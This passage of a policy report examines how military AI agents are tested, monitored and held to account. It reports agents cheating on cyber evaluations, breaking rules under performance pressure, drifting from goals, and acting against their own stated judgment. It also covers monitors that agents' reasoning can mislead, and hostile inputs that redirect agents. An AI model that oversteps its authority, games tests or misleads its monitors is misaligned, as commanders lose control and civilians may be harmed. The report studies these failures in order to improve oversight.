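In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public in November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that it solved AISI's hardest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about 50 dollars. That result measures the model's ability and does not show whether the fault in GPT-6.1 has been fixed.

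### Pressure and drift

AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But hacking exercises reward agents for getting around obstacles, so they may overstate how often agents exceed their limits in other work. Tests built around office work provide some evidence of how often this happens outside hacking.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which an agent must meet a performance goal that is easier to reach by breaking a rule. In some versions the instructions demand the result outright, and in others the only pressure comes from the goal itself. In the results as first published, the 12 models tested broke rules in 1.3 to 71.4 percent of cases, with nine of them between 30 and 50 percent. A headquarters that judged its agents by the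 number of targets they produced per hour would create the same kind of pressure.

Agents can also drift from a goal gradually. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job and then exposed them to competing goals. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but every model drifted to some degree. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study, but Richard and colleagues cite more recent benchmarks of agent memory in which agents often failed to preserve their objectives over long runs, especially when the work involved many subgoals. A limit that a commander typed in at 0400 may therefore have less influence on the agent's output by noon, whereas a limit stored in an enforcement point does not change over time.

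By contrast, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by four models that acted as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The models were GPT-5 and three versions of Claude, all older and less capable than Mythos 5 or Astra, so the finding is mainly evidence that overstepping depends on the model and the setting.

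### What carries over to a headquarters

None of these tests involved a military system, so their rates should not be applied to military systems. The testers chose general-purpose models, told many of them to break into something, and removed the filters. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given open internet access and disabled filters. He has a point, but a military user might create similar conditions on purpose. An army that wants an agent to attack enemy networks has to switch off whatever blocks such attacks, and Nichols already removes trained refusals from the models he runs.

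The causes of these failures do carry over to military settings. Testers left a limit unstated because it seemed obvious. They also gave agents broader access than the task required, and the agents used it when the permitted route looked closed. Restating the limit in words helped less than one would hope. None of this depends on the task being a hacking exercise, and a supply agent with an open database login and a shortage of artillery shells is in much the same position.

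The closest military evidence comes from a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team that asked a planning tool running GPT-4o for recommendations. The tool's first plan did not account for the team's limited resources. The players noticed half an hour into the game, and even then one of them deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. The model was more than a year old, and it only gave advice. Still, the plan looked sound even though it left out resource limits, which are about the most basic limits a staff works under.

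Hostile content in an agent's inputs can also redirect the agent, because a language model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text. The accidents above did not involve this danger, but it is greater in war, where an enemy may control part of what a reconnaissance agent reads. Richard and colleagues note that checking the format and range of incoming data does not establish that it is safe.

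### One strike proposal under two kinds of rule

If written instructions are unreliable, as many limits as possible should be written as rules that a program can check. How many can be written this way depends on the facts the program has.

For example, a brigade is hunting rocket launchers in a valley. At 0740 its agent requests a strike on a vehicle beside a farmhouse, 620 meters from the clinic. The enforcement point checks the request against the commander's limits.

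| Rule | What the program compares | Result | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the valley | The vehicle's position with a stored boundary | Pass | The position |
| Between 0400 and 1000 | The time with the permitted window | Pass | The clock |
| At least 500 meters from the clinic | Two sets of coordinates | Pass | That the clinic is where the map shows it |
| No more than two strikes in all | A counter | Pass, with one used | That every strike reached the counter |
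| Rocket launchers only | A label with the permitted class | Pass | The vision model that wrote the label |

The trust is harder to justify in the lower rows of the table. Clock and position readings can be wrong, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation, but engineers know how to measure those errors and cross-check the readings. The last row is a different kind of problem, because the program checks only the label, which may be wrong.

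The law of war requires more than these five rules. Under the principle of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Here, they must determine whether the vehicle is a launcher or something else, such as a drilling rig with its mast lowered. A program can block the strike unless there is supporting evidence, such as matching identifications from two independent sensors. That would reduce mistakes, but both sensors could still misidentify a drilling rig as a launcher.

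Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Part of this can be calculated. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a family of six is in a farmhouse, and a strike would give each person inside a 40 percent chance of being killed. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.3 × 6 × 0.4, or 0.72. A commander could set a cap of 1.0, above which only a general may approve a strike, and a program could enforce that cap perfectly.

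The result depends on the 30 percent estimate being accurate. If smoke from the chimney means that the real chance is 90 percent, the expected number of deaths is 2.16, more than twice the cap, but a program without that fact still approves the strike. A cap also leaves out military advantage, the other half of the legal comparison. An expected 0.72 deaths might be acceptable if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded river crossing, and clearly excessive if its crew has abandoned it with no rockets left. Someone could score military advantage too, but there is no agreed formula for weighing a family's lives against a launcher. Whoever chose the formula would be making the proportionality judgment in advance, for situations they had not seen.

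Checkable rules work best as necessary conditions. A strike that fails any of them should not go ahead, and one that passes them all still needs a person to decide whether it is lawful. The danger is that this person may see that every check has passed and assume the strike is lawful.

The same difficulty arises in orders that don't involve the law of war. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that makes two proposals, each to reassign one unit. The first would move a maintenance unit between support areas. The second would move a unit that is protecting the main attack, leaving the attack exposed an hour before it begins. A rule that lets the agent reassign one unit at a time would permit both. A staff officer could write a rule to protect the second unit once she had thought of the case, but the agent can generate more combinations than she can foresee.

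### Checking steps and checking trajectories

A step check examines one proposed action at a time. It is quick, it can block the action, and anyone can see afterwards which rule applied. But it would pass all three battery moves that left the bridge uncovered, because each was within the agent's authority.

The remedy is often a better step rule. If the enforcement point tracks the batteries' positions, the commander can require at least one to cover the bridge at all times, and the check will refuse any move that would leave it uncovered. Rules about order work the same way. For example, a headquarters could refuse any strike request unless an officer has viewed fresh imagery of that target in the past ten minutes. Both rules concern the sequence of actions, but a program can apply them one step at a time if it keeps a record of what has happened. However, someone has to think of these rules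 in advance.

A monitor has to read the whole trajectory and judge whether it makes sense if it is to catch sequences that nobody foresaw. OpenAI now monitors Astra and similar models this way inside the company, including their written reasoning. The monitor is usually another AI model, so it makes mistakes. For example, a monitor might flag 95 percent of bad runs and 2 percent of good ones. If one run in 200 were bad, then in 10,000 runs it would flag about 48 of the 50 bad ones and 199 good ones, so about four alarms in five would be false. A targeting staff that kept seeing false alarms might well stop taking the alarms seriously. Reading the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Mythos 5 produced statements that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

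Late detection is the other weakness. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the first alert, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. The institute had general security monitoring but did not monitor the evaluation as it ran. In a headquarters, a review three days later may help an inquiry, but it would come too late to prevent a strike.

Some trajectories also involve more than one agent. In the AISI runs, one agent left accounts that others picked up, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated on a shared board. A monitor that follows each agent separately would have captured only fragments of this activity. Monitoring all of it requires the agents' combined record, so in a coalition each country would have to give the others access to its agents' logs.

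In the AISI incident, a simple step rule would have helped more than any of this. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and a short list of permitted download sites would have blocked their access to most of the rest of it. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations.

### Which limits can bind now

Commanders can use existing technology to enforce limits on area, time, number of strikes and expiry, as well as on which databases an agent may change and whose signature releases a weapon. These limits hold even if the model does not follow its instructions, provided that every way the agent can act passes through the check and somebody keeps the stored maps and lists up to date. AISI's agents used a route that the testers had left open rather than breaking out of their sandbox, and a headquarters could just as easily leave one open.

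Other limits look equally firm but depend on information from the agent. A limit of "confirmed targets only" means little if the agent itself marks targets as confirmed. A cap on civilian deaths has the same flaw if the agent estimates how many people are in the building, and so does a rule to consult an officer in doubtful cases if the agent decides which cases are doubtful. A commander can find these limits by checking where the program gets the value it tests for each one. If the value comes from the agent or another model it uses, the commander should treat the limit as advice until a separate sensor, database or person supplies the value.

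Limits on what an agent may leave out are even harder to enforce, because when an agent omits something, there is no action for the enforcement point to block. A headquarters could use a separate, simple program to search the files and show the officer every recent report of civilians within 200 meters of a proposed target, regardless of how the agent assessed it. In the warehouse case, this program would have shown the officer the patrol's report about the families, as long as the patrol had recorded the location correctly.

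## Whether test results stay valid after fielding

A test shows how an agent behaved on that day. A month later, the agent may have built up memories and gained new tools, so it may behave differently even if nobody has changed its software. A commander who relies on the test needs some reason to think the result still applies.

### Assurance cases

Engineers record such reasons in an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that links the evidence to the claims. For example, an engineer claims that a bridge can carry 60-ton tanks. Her evidence is that a 60-ton load crossed it safely in May. Her argument is that tanks put their weight on the deck in the same way, and that the river has not worn away the piers since then. If the river flooded in June, her argument would no longer hold, even though the load did cross safely in May.

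Richard and colleagues think the argument linking test evidence to claims about an agent is the weak part of the case for agents. A staff might claim that its planning agent doesn't task other brigades' drones, and offer 300 clean test runs as evidence. The runs support the claim only if the fielded agent has much the same memory, tools and work as the tested one. A program could complete every required test without anyone checking whether the two are that similar.

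According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), assurance cases have traditionally relied on a fairly stable product and body of evidence, and on people who manage each change. Autonomous AI systems make all of these conditions harder to meet, partly because they may select or summarize some of the evidence about themselves. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) sets a strict rule that evidence from one deployment does not transfer to another. Under this rule, a brigade could not rely on a neighboring brigade's tests of the same agent if the two brigades connected it to different databases. The rule seems right for the agent's own behavior but too strict for the enforcement point, because a proof that the enforcement software rejects unsigned orders doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

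An official outside the test organization, rather than testers and evaluators, usually decides whether a case is good enough. That official also weighs military need, cost and schedule.

### The review of 240 testing practices

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from official bodies in the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 practices, counting a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists, chosen through personal contacts, for 30 to 60 minutes each.

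They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices depend on, in four groups. They argue that the properties of agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort the system's behavior into classes and let a few cases stand for each class. |
| | They know what inputs the system will receive. |
| | They know which databases, tools and platforms it will connect to. |
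| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a process that does not change. |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system. |
| | The system's objective stays the same throughout. |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time. |

The review's argument is based on public documents, with no experiments on agents. Classified programs may have solved some of these problems, and written guidance omits much of what experienced testers do. Richard and colleagues look for ways to restore only the first seven assumptions. The invented command scenarios in their paper make these assumptions easier to judge.

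### A coalition, a maritime picture and a campaign plan

Suppose four allied nations connect their own agents to a coalition agent that combines their reports, and a fifth nation joins after testers have certified the arrangement. The fifth nation adds a technical connection and brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authorization. The certified list of connections, which helped define what each nation was answerable for, is now out of date, and no national authority has approved the new arrangement.

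Testers also have trouble explaining changes in accuracy when an agent chooses its own data sources. Suppose they run a ship-tracking agent in clear weather and in rain to learn how rain affects it. In the rain it queries sonar instead of radar, and its accuracy falls. They can't tell whether the rain or the switch to sonar was responsible without many more runs and a record of every source the agent used.

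Test results for the same maritime agent can become invalid without any declared change. The agent maintains a picture of the sea that each watch hands to the next. One evening a radar contact fades near an island, and the agent infers that the ship has anchored there. The next watch officer sees a ship at anchor and can't tell that this was a guess. By morning the agent may be recommending that patrol aircraft search elsewhere. Because the software version is the same, configuration records show no change and current practice does not call for a new test. Wiping the agent's memory at every watch would return it to the state that testers examined, but would also remove the continuity that the navy wanted.

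Changing objectives are hard to test for similar reasons. An agent that coordinates several levels of command might move reconnaissance from the north to the south because new intelligence justifies it, or because it has misread the commander's intent. An outside observer would see the same move in either case, and subordinate units start changing their own tasks before anyone learns the reason for it.

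Composability fails most visibly in the campaign-planning scenario, where separate subagents plan each part of the campaign. Each plan could pass its own test even if the supply plan has ammunition arriving on Thursday and the strike plan uses it on Wednesday. Staff officers would once have noticed the conflict while talking to each other, but the orchestrator has replaced those conversations.

Combining safe parts can also create a security problem. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), whom Richard and colleagues cite, tested two models that each produced unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time under attack. An attacker who used both together succeeded 43 percent of the time. This result is good evidence that testers can't certify a team by certifying each agent separately. It doesn't predict how often a team of military agents would fail, because the attacker in the experiment combined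 the models deliberately.

Testing the whole team is necessary, but the results may be inconclusive too. Richard and colleagues report that for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A headquarters comparing two designs could easily choose one that scored better only by chance.

### What 300 clean runs show

A clean test record does not rule out violations after fielding, even if the agent has not changed since testing. Suppose an agent never exceeds its authority in 300 test runs. If the runs are independent and the chance of a violation on each is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.0099, so the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is roughly 1 percent. An agent with a higher rate would produce 300 clean runs less than one time in 20.

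A rate of 1 percent would still mean about ten violations in 1,000 tasks. The agent may be much better than that, but the test can't show it. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to lower the bound to 0.1 percent.

Retained memory breaks the assumption that the runs are independent. Suppose testers divide the 300 runs into 30 chains of ten, and the agent keeps its memory within each chain. If it learns in the first run to check with an officer before moving a unit, it may also check in the next nine. Those nine runs then add less evidence than nine fresh starts would. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the number of runs, m is the length of a chain and r is the correlation between runs in the same chain.

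| Correlation within a chain | Equivalent independent runs | 95 percent upper bound | Possible violations in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0 percent | 10 |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8 percent | 28 |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5 percent | 95 |

Testers could wipe the agent's memory before every run, which would make the runs much closer to independent. But the result would apply only to an agent with an empty memory, and after 40 days of service the agent's memory is no longer empty. Its violation rate could by then be lower or higher, and the 300 runs would give no bound for it.

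Adding a tool after the test can make the test bound too low even if memory has no effect. Suppose the agent gains access to an allied database and uses it in 5 percent of its tasks. The original 1 percent bound on violations covers only the other 95 percent. In the worst case, the agent exceeds its authority every time it uses the database, and the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 percent + 0.05 × 100 percent, or about 6 percent. This is unlikely, but the original test does not rule it out.

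### Ten claims that testers might support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public testing methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable for campaign planning." They propose ten narrower claims that testers might support as the methods mature.

| Claim | How testers might support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is reliable in a specified role and setting. | Sample test scenarios from a declared set of conditions, as makers of self-driving cars do. | Battlefields are harder to describe in advance than roads, and an enemy exploits whatever the description omits. |
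| Testers can recognize a bad plan even if its final answer looks acceptable. | Grade each step and tool call. | Reviewing every step is slow and expensive. |
| A program checks high-consequence actions before they take effect. | Write the limits as formal rules. | Goals in ordinary language are too vague. |
| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation. | Repeat a task many times from the same starting memory. | A good average can hide erratic behavior on particular tasks. |
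| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified. | Replay recorded runs and alter one memory at a time. | Few systems record where each memory came from. |
| A correction reaches everything that depends on the mistake in time. | Track which conclusions the agent drew from which facts. | Harm may occur before every copy changes. |
| Testers know how a team of agents departs from what tests of its members predict. | Vary the team's structure as well as the scenario. | The number of combinations grows quickly. |
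| They can observe and stress the messages between agents. | Distort messages and measure the effects downstream. | Known attacks provide only a starting set of distortions. |
| They can trace a team's failure to its origin. | Plant known faults at the points where agents hand over work. | Checks at a handover can miss a message that is well formed but false. |
| They can detect behavior that appears only in the team. | Monitor how agents coordinate over time. | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds. |

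Some of these methods use one AI model to grade another's trajectory, which costs less than paying people to read thousands of steps. But rewording the grading instructions without changing their meaning can change the verdict. An agent's written explanation can also mislead the grader. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, altering an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use model graders to find runs worth examining, but not to certify a system.

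Replaying runs is more promising for finding out why an agent changed. In the maritime example, testers could delete the memory that a ship is anchored near the island and run the agent again with the same sensor data. If it now sends an aircraft there in most runs, that memory was probably why it hadn't before. The test works only if someone recorded the sensor data and the memory's origin at the time. The replay also relies on recorded responses from other systems, which may have answered differently if the agent had sent them a different query.

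Correcting the mistake can be harder than finding it. By the time an officer deletes the false anchorage, a subagent may have used it in a fuel plan and an ally may have copied it into its own operating picture. Richard and colleagues describe software that links each belief to the summaries and actions that depend on it, so that a correction can follow those links, but they note that damage may still accumulate before all the copies change. The correction also comes too late if the aircraft has already searched the wrong area.

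### What continuous evaluation would involve

Some evidence about an agent can be gathered only after it is fielded, so Richard and colleagues want the decision to field it to become "a continuing act." Civilian fields already work somewhat like this. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds a pattern of "continuous recertification" in safety-critical work, where monitoring can trigger a new safety evaluation when conditions change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) connects safety claims to live measurements. Neither paper shows that the approach works in a command post.

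For the maritime agent, a navy would first declare a mission envelope. The envelope might allow the agent to track surface ships in one sea area, using nine listed sensors, and to recommend patrols to a watch officer. Test results would apply only inside that envelope. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that an assurance case also state which changes require restricting the system or validating it again. The navy would then have decided how to handle a tenth sensor before adding one.

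The navy would then monitor the agent's behavior as well as the data it receives. Richard and colleagues describe one method: keep a frozen copy of the agent as testers certified it, periodically run the copy on a sample of live inputs, and compare its recommendations with the fielded agent's. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy disagree on 6 percent of recommendations through ordinary variation. In a weekly sample of 200, that is about 12 disagreements, and chance would rarely produce more than 19. If the fielded agent disagrees with the copy 28 times, the agent's behavior has almost certainly changed.

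A change in an agent's behavior after fielding may be an improvement. For example, after weeks of watching an area, the agent may have learned that a certain fishing fleet sails without lights. An evaluator has to examine a sample of the cases where the fielded agent and the tested version disagree before anyone can call the change drift.

Comparison with a frozen copy also detects slow changes that other monitors miss. Suppose disagreements rise by one a week, from 12 to 28 over 16 weeks. A monitor that compares each week with the week before would probably never raise an alarm. Measured against the frozen copy, disagreements would pass 19 in the eighth week. Richard and colleagues make the same point about thresholds that adapt to recent behavior, which can react quickly to sudden changes but adjust to gradual ones.

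Once evaluators have accepted a change, they need to re-baseline the agent, which means measuring its ordinary variation again and certifying the new state as the reference. They could do this without discarding all of its memory, by freezing the parts of the system that take actions and letting only the memory adapt. They could also borrow from American medical regulation, which lets a manufacturer agree in advance on a limited range of changes to a device. A navy might approve new map data this way but require a new test for any new tool.

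The test results also need an expiry date, in case the monitors miss a change. The navy might let the results lapse after 90 days or 1,000 tasks, whichever comes first, or immediately if someone adds a tool or replaces the model. Richard and colleagues would reopen the assurance case for a team of agents whenever an agent joins or the team's structure changes, even if testers have certified the new agent separately.

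An expiry date on test results is useful only if something changes when they expire. An enforcement point could automatically narrow the agent's authority. For example, the agent could still display contacts but not request patrols until testers renew the results. The same rule could apply when the agent's disagreements with the frozen copy exceed a set number. That number should be secret, like the thresholds in Sahoo's control score.

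Testing cannot remove all uncertainty, and Richard and colleagues want a specific person or office to take responsibility for what remains. For the maritime agent, this might be the fleet's operations officer. She would sign a statement that nobody has tested the agent during heavy jamming and decide whether it may operate in those conditions.

The biggest gap in this scheme, as Richard and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody knows how much an agent's behavior should change before it is retested, returned to an earlier version or retired. The figures of 90 days and 19 disagreements are invented, and a real navy would have little evidence for choosing better ones. Many of the methods also come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

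### American testing rules

Pentagon policy already provides for continued testing after fielding. Directive 3000.09 calls for monitoring of autonomous weapons, and a newer software instruction covers AI-enabled capabilities more generally. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the instruction took effect on 8 September. It directs Pentagon components to determine the risks of each use, verify performance before deployment and monitor performance benchmarks continuously during operation. The instruction mainly concerns software development, so it is unclear how a headquarters would apply it to a targeting agent.

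Knowing what to monitor is the harder problem. Richard and colleagues, citing 2025 guidance from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, report that monitoring practice is more mature for data than for agent behavior. A monitor might detect that an agent is receiving blurrier images but miss that it has stopped requesting a second image before it recommends a target. They also found that regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work, is tied to declared software releases and offers no method for setting a new baseline when an agent's behavior changes without a software change.

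Congress has ordered a common framework, which could help. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual US defense authorization act, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write standards and test procedures for AI models. The framework must include "time periods for validating" the models, which could become expiry dates for evidence. The section set deadlines of 1 June 2026 for the team, 1 June 2027 for the framework and 1 January 2028 for an assessment of all major AI systems. It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the team on time.

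The law's wording leaves two gaps for agents. First, it calls for standards for models, but an agent's behavior also depends on its memory, its tools and the other agents it works with. Second, a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it each year and it meets other conditions. Maven has far more users, but a separate agent that helps 40 officers choose targets would not qualify, even if its mistakes could be serious.

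Officials at CDAO, which leads the team, told GAO that they were unlikely to fill vacancies in the responsible AI division while the office was reorganizing, according to Military Times. The Pentagon has since renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only two leaders and that spokespersons declined to confirm who directs Maven. The Pentagon may well have someone directing it, but an allied officer or a member of the public couldn't tell who is responsible for the platform's remaining risks.

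The House Armed Services Committee's print for the unfinished 2027 defense bill includes an AI incident reporting program and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Through the reporting program, one headquarters could learn about failures that another had already seen.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support. NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports that the order allowed 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a total of 46. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had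 partially recovered to 45 positions by September 2025, the latest public figure, but this may not have been a recovery, since the order already allowed almost the same number.

The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year. Some programs left the list for reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing. But the reorganization also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and staff told GAO that they now cover more programs, often outside their expertise. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight," as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO identified a risk but did not find that any weapon had reached troops with a hidden defect because of the cuts.

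Software may also escape DOT&E's attention because the Pentagon can buy new systems through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts in February 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E staff worried the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. The auditors asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programs, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data, which it now keeps in a contractor's repository. Continuous evaluation would depend on such a store because measuring drift requires earlier results.

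Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that DOT&E removed its reports from public view, and that an official cited the danger that adversaries would use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for detailed weapons reports, but the office could have published shorter versions. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers called the staff cuts "costly and reckless."

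Congress has barred the defense secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless he first gives it a specified certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses, which is one of the few ways to learn how an agent behaves when someone is trying to mislead it.

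### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's defense ministry published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The directive covers governance, development and assurance throughout an AI system's life, and calls for senior officers responsible for AI within the ministry's organizations. These officers could be well suited to take responsibility for the uncertainty that remains after testing.

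The structure is promising, but its effect on agents depends on what British officials treat as a change. If only a new software version counts, the maritime agent could keep its mistaken anchorage from one watch to the next without triggering a new assessment. Richard and colleagues included British practice in their review, so their finding about declared software releases is a reason for concern in Britain too.

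### Whether re-testing slows fielding

The Pentagon's leaders see delay as a danger too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025, according to Military Times. He meant the Pentagon should accept more uncertainty when buying weapons so that troops face less danger in battle. Test reports don't include the deaths of soldiers that can occur while they wait for a useful system.

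Re-testing is especially burdensome when models change often. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release and lets a board waive testing requirements that are not set by law. If every new model voided all earlier test evidence and a full test took six months, troops would always be using either an old model or an untested one.

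Kane and Chaudhry reply that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete for models that change constantly. They also argue that rushing can defeat its own purpose, because operators will learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has mapped how it fails. This is plausible but not certain, since automation bias could instead lead operators to trust the model too much. Officers might well do both, relying on an agent until its first obvious failure and then ignoring it even when it is right.

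A stronger reply is that most re-testing doesn't have to repeat the whole test. In the allied database example, 29 clean runs with the new tool would lower the upper bound on its violation rate from 100 percent to just under 10 percent, and the overall bound would fall from about 6 percent to 1.4 percent. If each simulated run takes ten minutes and ten run at once, these 29 runs would take half an hour, while repeating all 300 would take five hours.

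A headquarters can also field a new model in stages. For example, the new model might only make recommendations for the first two weeks, while the certified one keeps its authority to redirect sensors. Troops would get some benefit from the new model immediately, and testers would collect evidence from real work.

In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office recommended changing Pentagon policy to involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, use digital models of weapons and seek regular user feedback. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. Perez reports that policies for software and urgent purchases already contained some of these practices, while policies for the programs that account for most weapons spending largely did not.

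The speed objection remains strong for tests that software can't run alone. Finding out how an agent performs against a skilled enemy takes red teams, realistic exercises and officers with time to spare, and five hours of simulation can't replace them. In a war, a commander might reasonably use an agent whose test results have expired because the alternative is worse. With continuous evaluation, she would at least know which results had expired and could bar the agent from actions that depended on them.

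## Who answers when an agent exceeds its authority

A commander who uses an agent after its test results have expired may have good reasons, but she will be asked to explain them if civilians die. Her superiors can relieve her simply because the deaths happened under her command. To convict her, a criminal court also needs proof of a guilty mind. A foreign government can demand compensation from her government without naming any officer.

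### Four kinds of responsibility

| Kind | Who answers | What someone has to prove | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command accountability | The commander, to her superiors | That it happened in her unit | A reprimand or the loss of her command |
| Command responsibility | The commander, in a criminal court | That her subordinates committed crimes, and that she knew or had reason to know and failed to act | Prison |
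| Direct liability | Whoever ordered or approved the attack | That this person had the state of mind the crime requires | Prison |
| State responsibility | The government | That its forces broke an international rule | An apology or compensation |

Command accountability comes with the post. A navy may relieve a captain whose ship ran aground while she slept, because she answers for the whole ship. Hepworth and colleagues quote Australian doctrine, which lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. An agent can take over some of the decisions, but the commander remains accountable. Agents do little to weaken this principle, because it doesn't require proof of fault. Its weakness is that superiors choose whether to apply it, and they may share the blame.

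A military can discipline people for a mistake without charging them with a crime. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. *“Mistakes” in War*, a 2024 law paper, recounts that the American general in charge told the Senate the attack was a mistake. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. The paper proposes legal responsibility for recklessness, which could cover some unintended harm.

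Direct liability doesn't depend on rank. An officer who orders a strike on people she knows to be civilians commits a war crime herself, whether an agent or a corporal supplied the coordinates.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions, under article 7 of the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. An army that connects an AI agent to its weapons would have a hard time arguing that the agent's actions were someone else's. Payment can still take years. USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

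### Where command responsibility comes from

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War, while troops there murdered tens of thousands of civilians. An American military commission tried him in 1945 for failing to control them. The charge did not accuse him of ordering the killings, and his lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from the units responsible. The commission sentenced him to death, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld its authority to try him, writing that commanders must take appropriate measures within their power to protect civilians. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that nobody had alleged Yamashita knew of the crimes. Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission inferred his knowledge or punished him for not finding out.

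The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) put a more careful rule into a treaty. Under article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of responsibility if they knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 also requires commanders to make sure that their troops know the rules, prevent breaches, and start disciplinary or criminal proceedings against those who commit them. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

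The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed a working test for command responsibility in the Čelebići case (trial judgment 1998, main appeal 2001), which concerned a Bosnian prison camp where guards killed and tortured detainees. Prosecutors had to show that the accused was the superior of those who committed the crimes, that he knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and that he failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the offenders. Rank alone doesn't make someone a superior; he must have effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent and punish offenses. The judges convicted the man who actually ran the camp and acquitted a more prominent figure who had no such control over the guards.

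In judging what a superior knew, the appeals judges counted information that put him on notice if it was available to him, even if he never read it. One of their examples was a report that soldiers had been drinking before a mission. But they refused to convict a superior merely for neglecting to seek out information.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, holds military commanders to a stricter standard than civilian superiors. Under Article 28, a commander can be responsible if she "should have known" in the circumstances that her forces were committing crimes or about to, and if the crimes resulted from her failure to exercise control properly. A civilian superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

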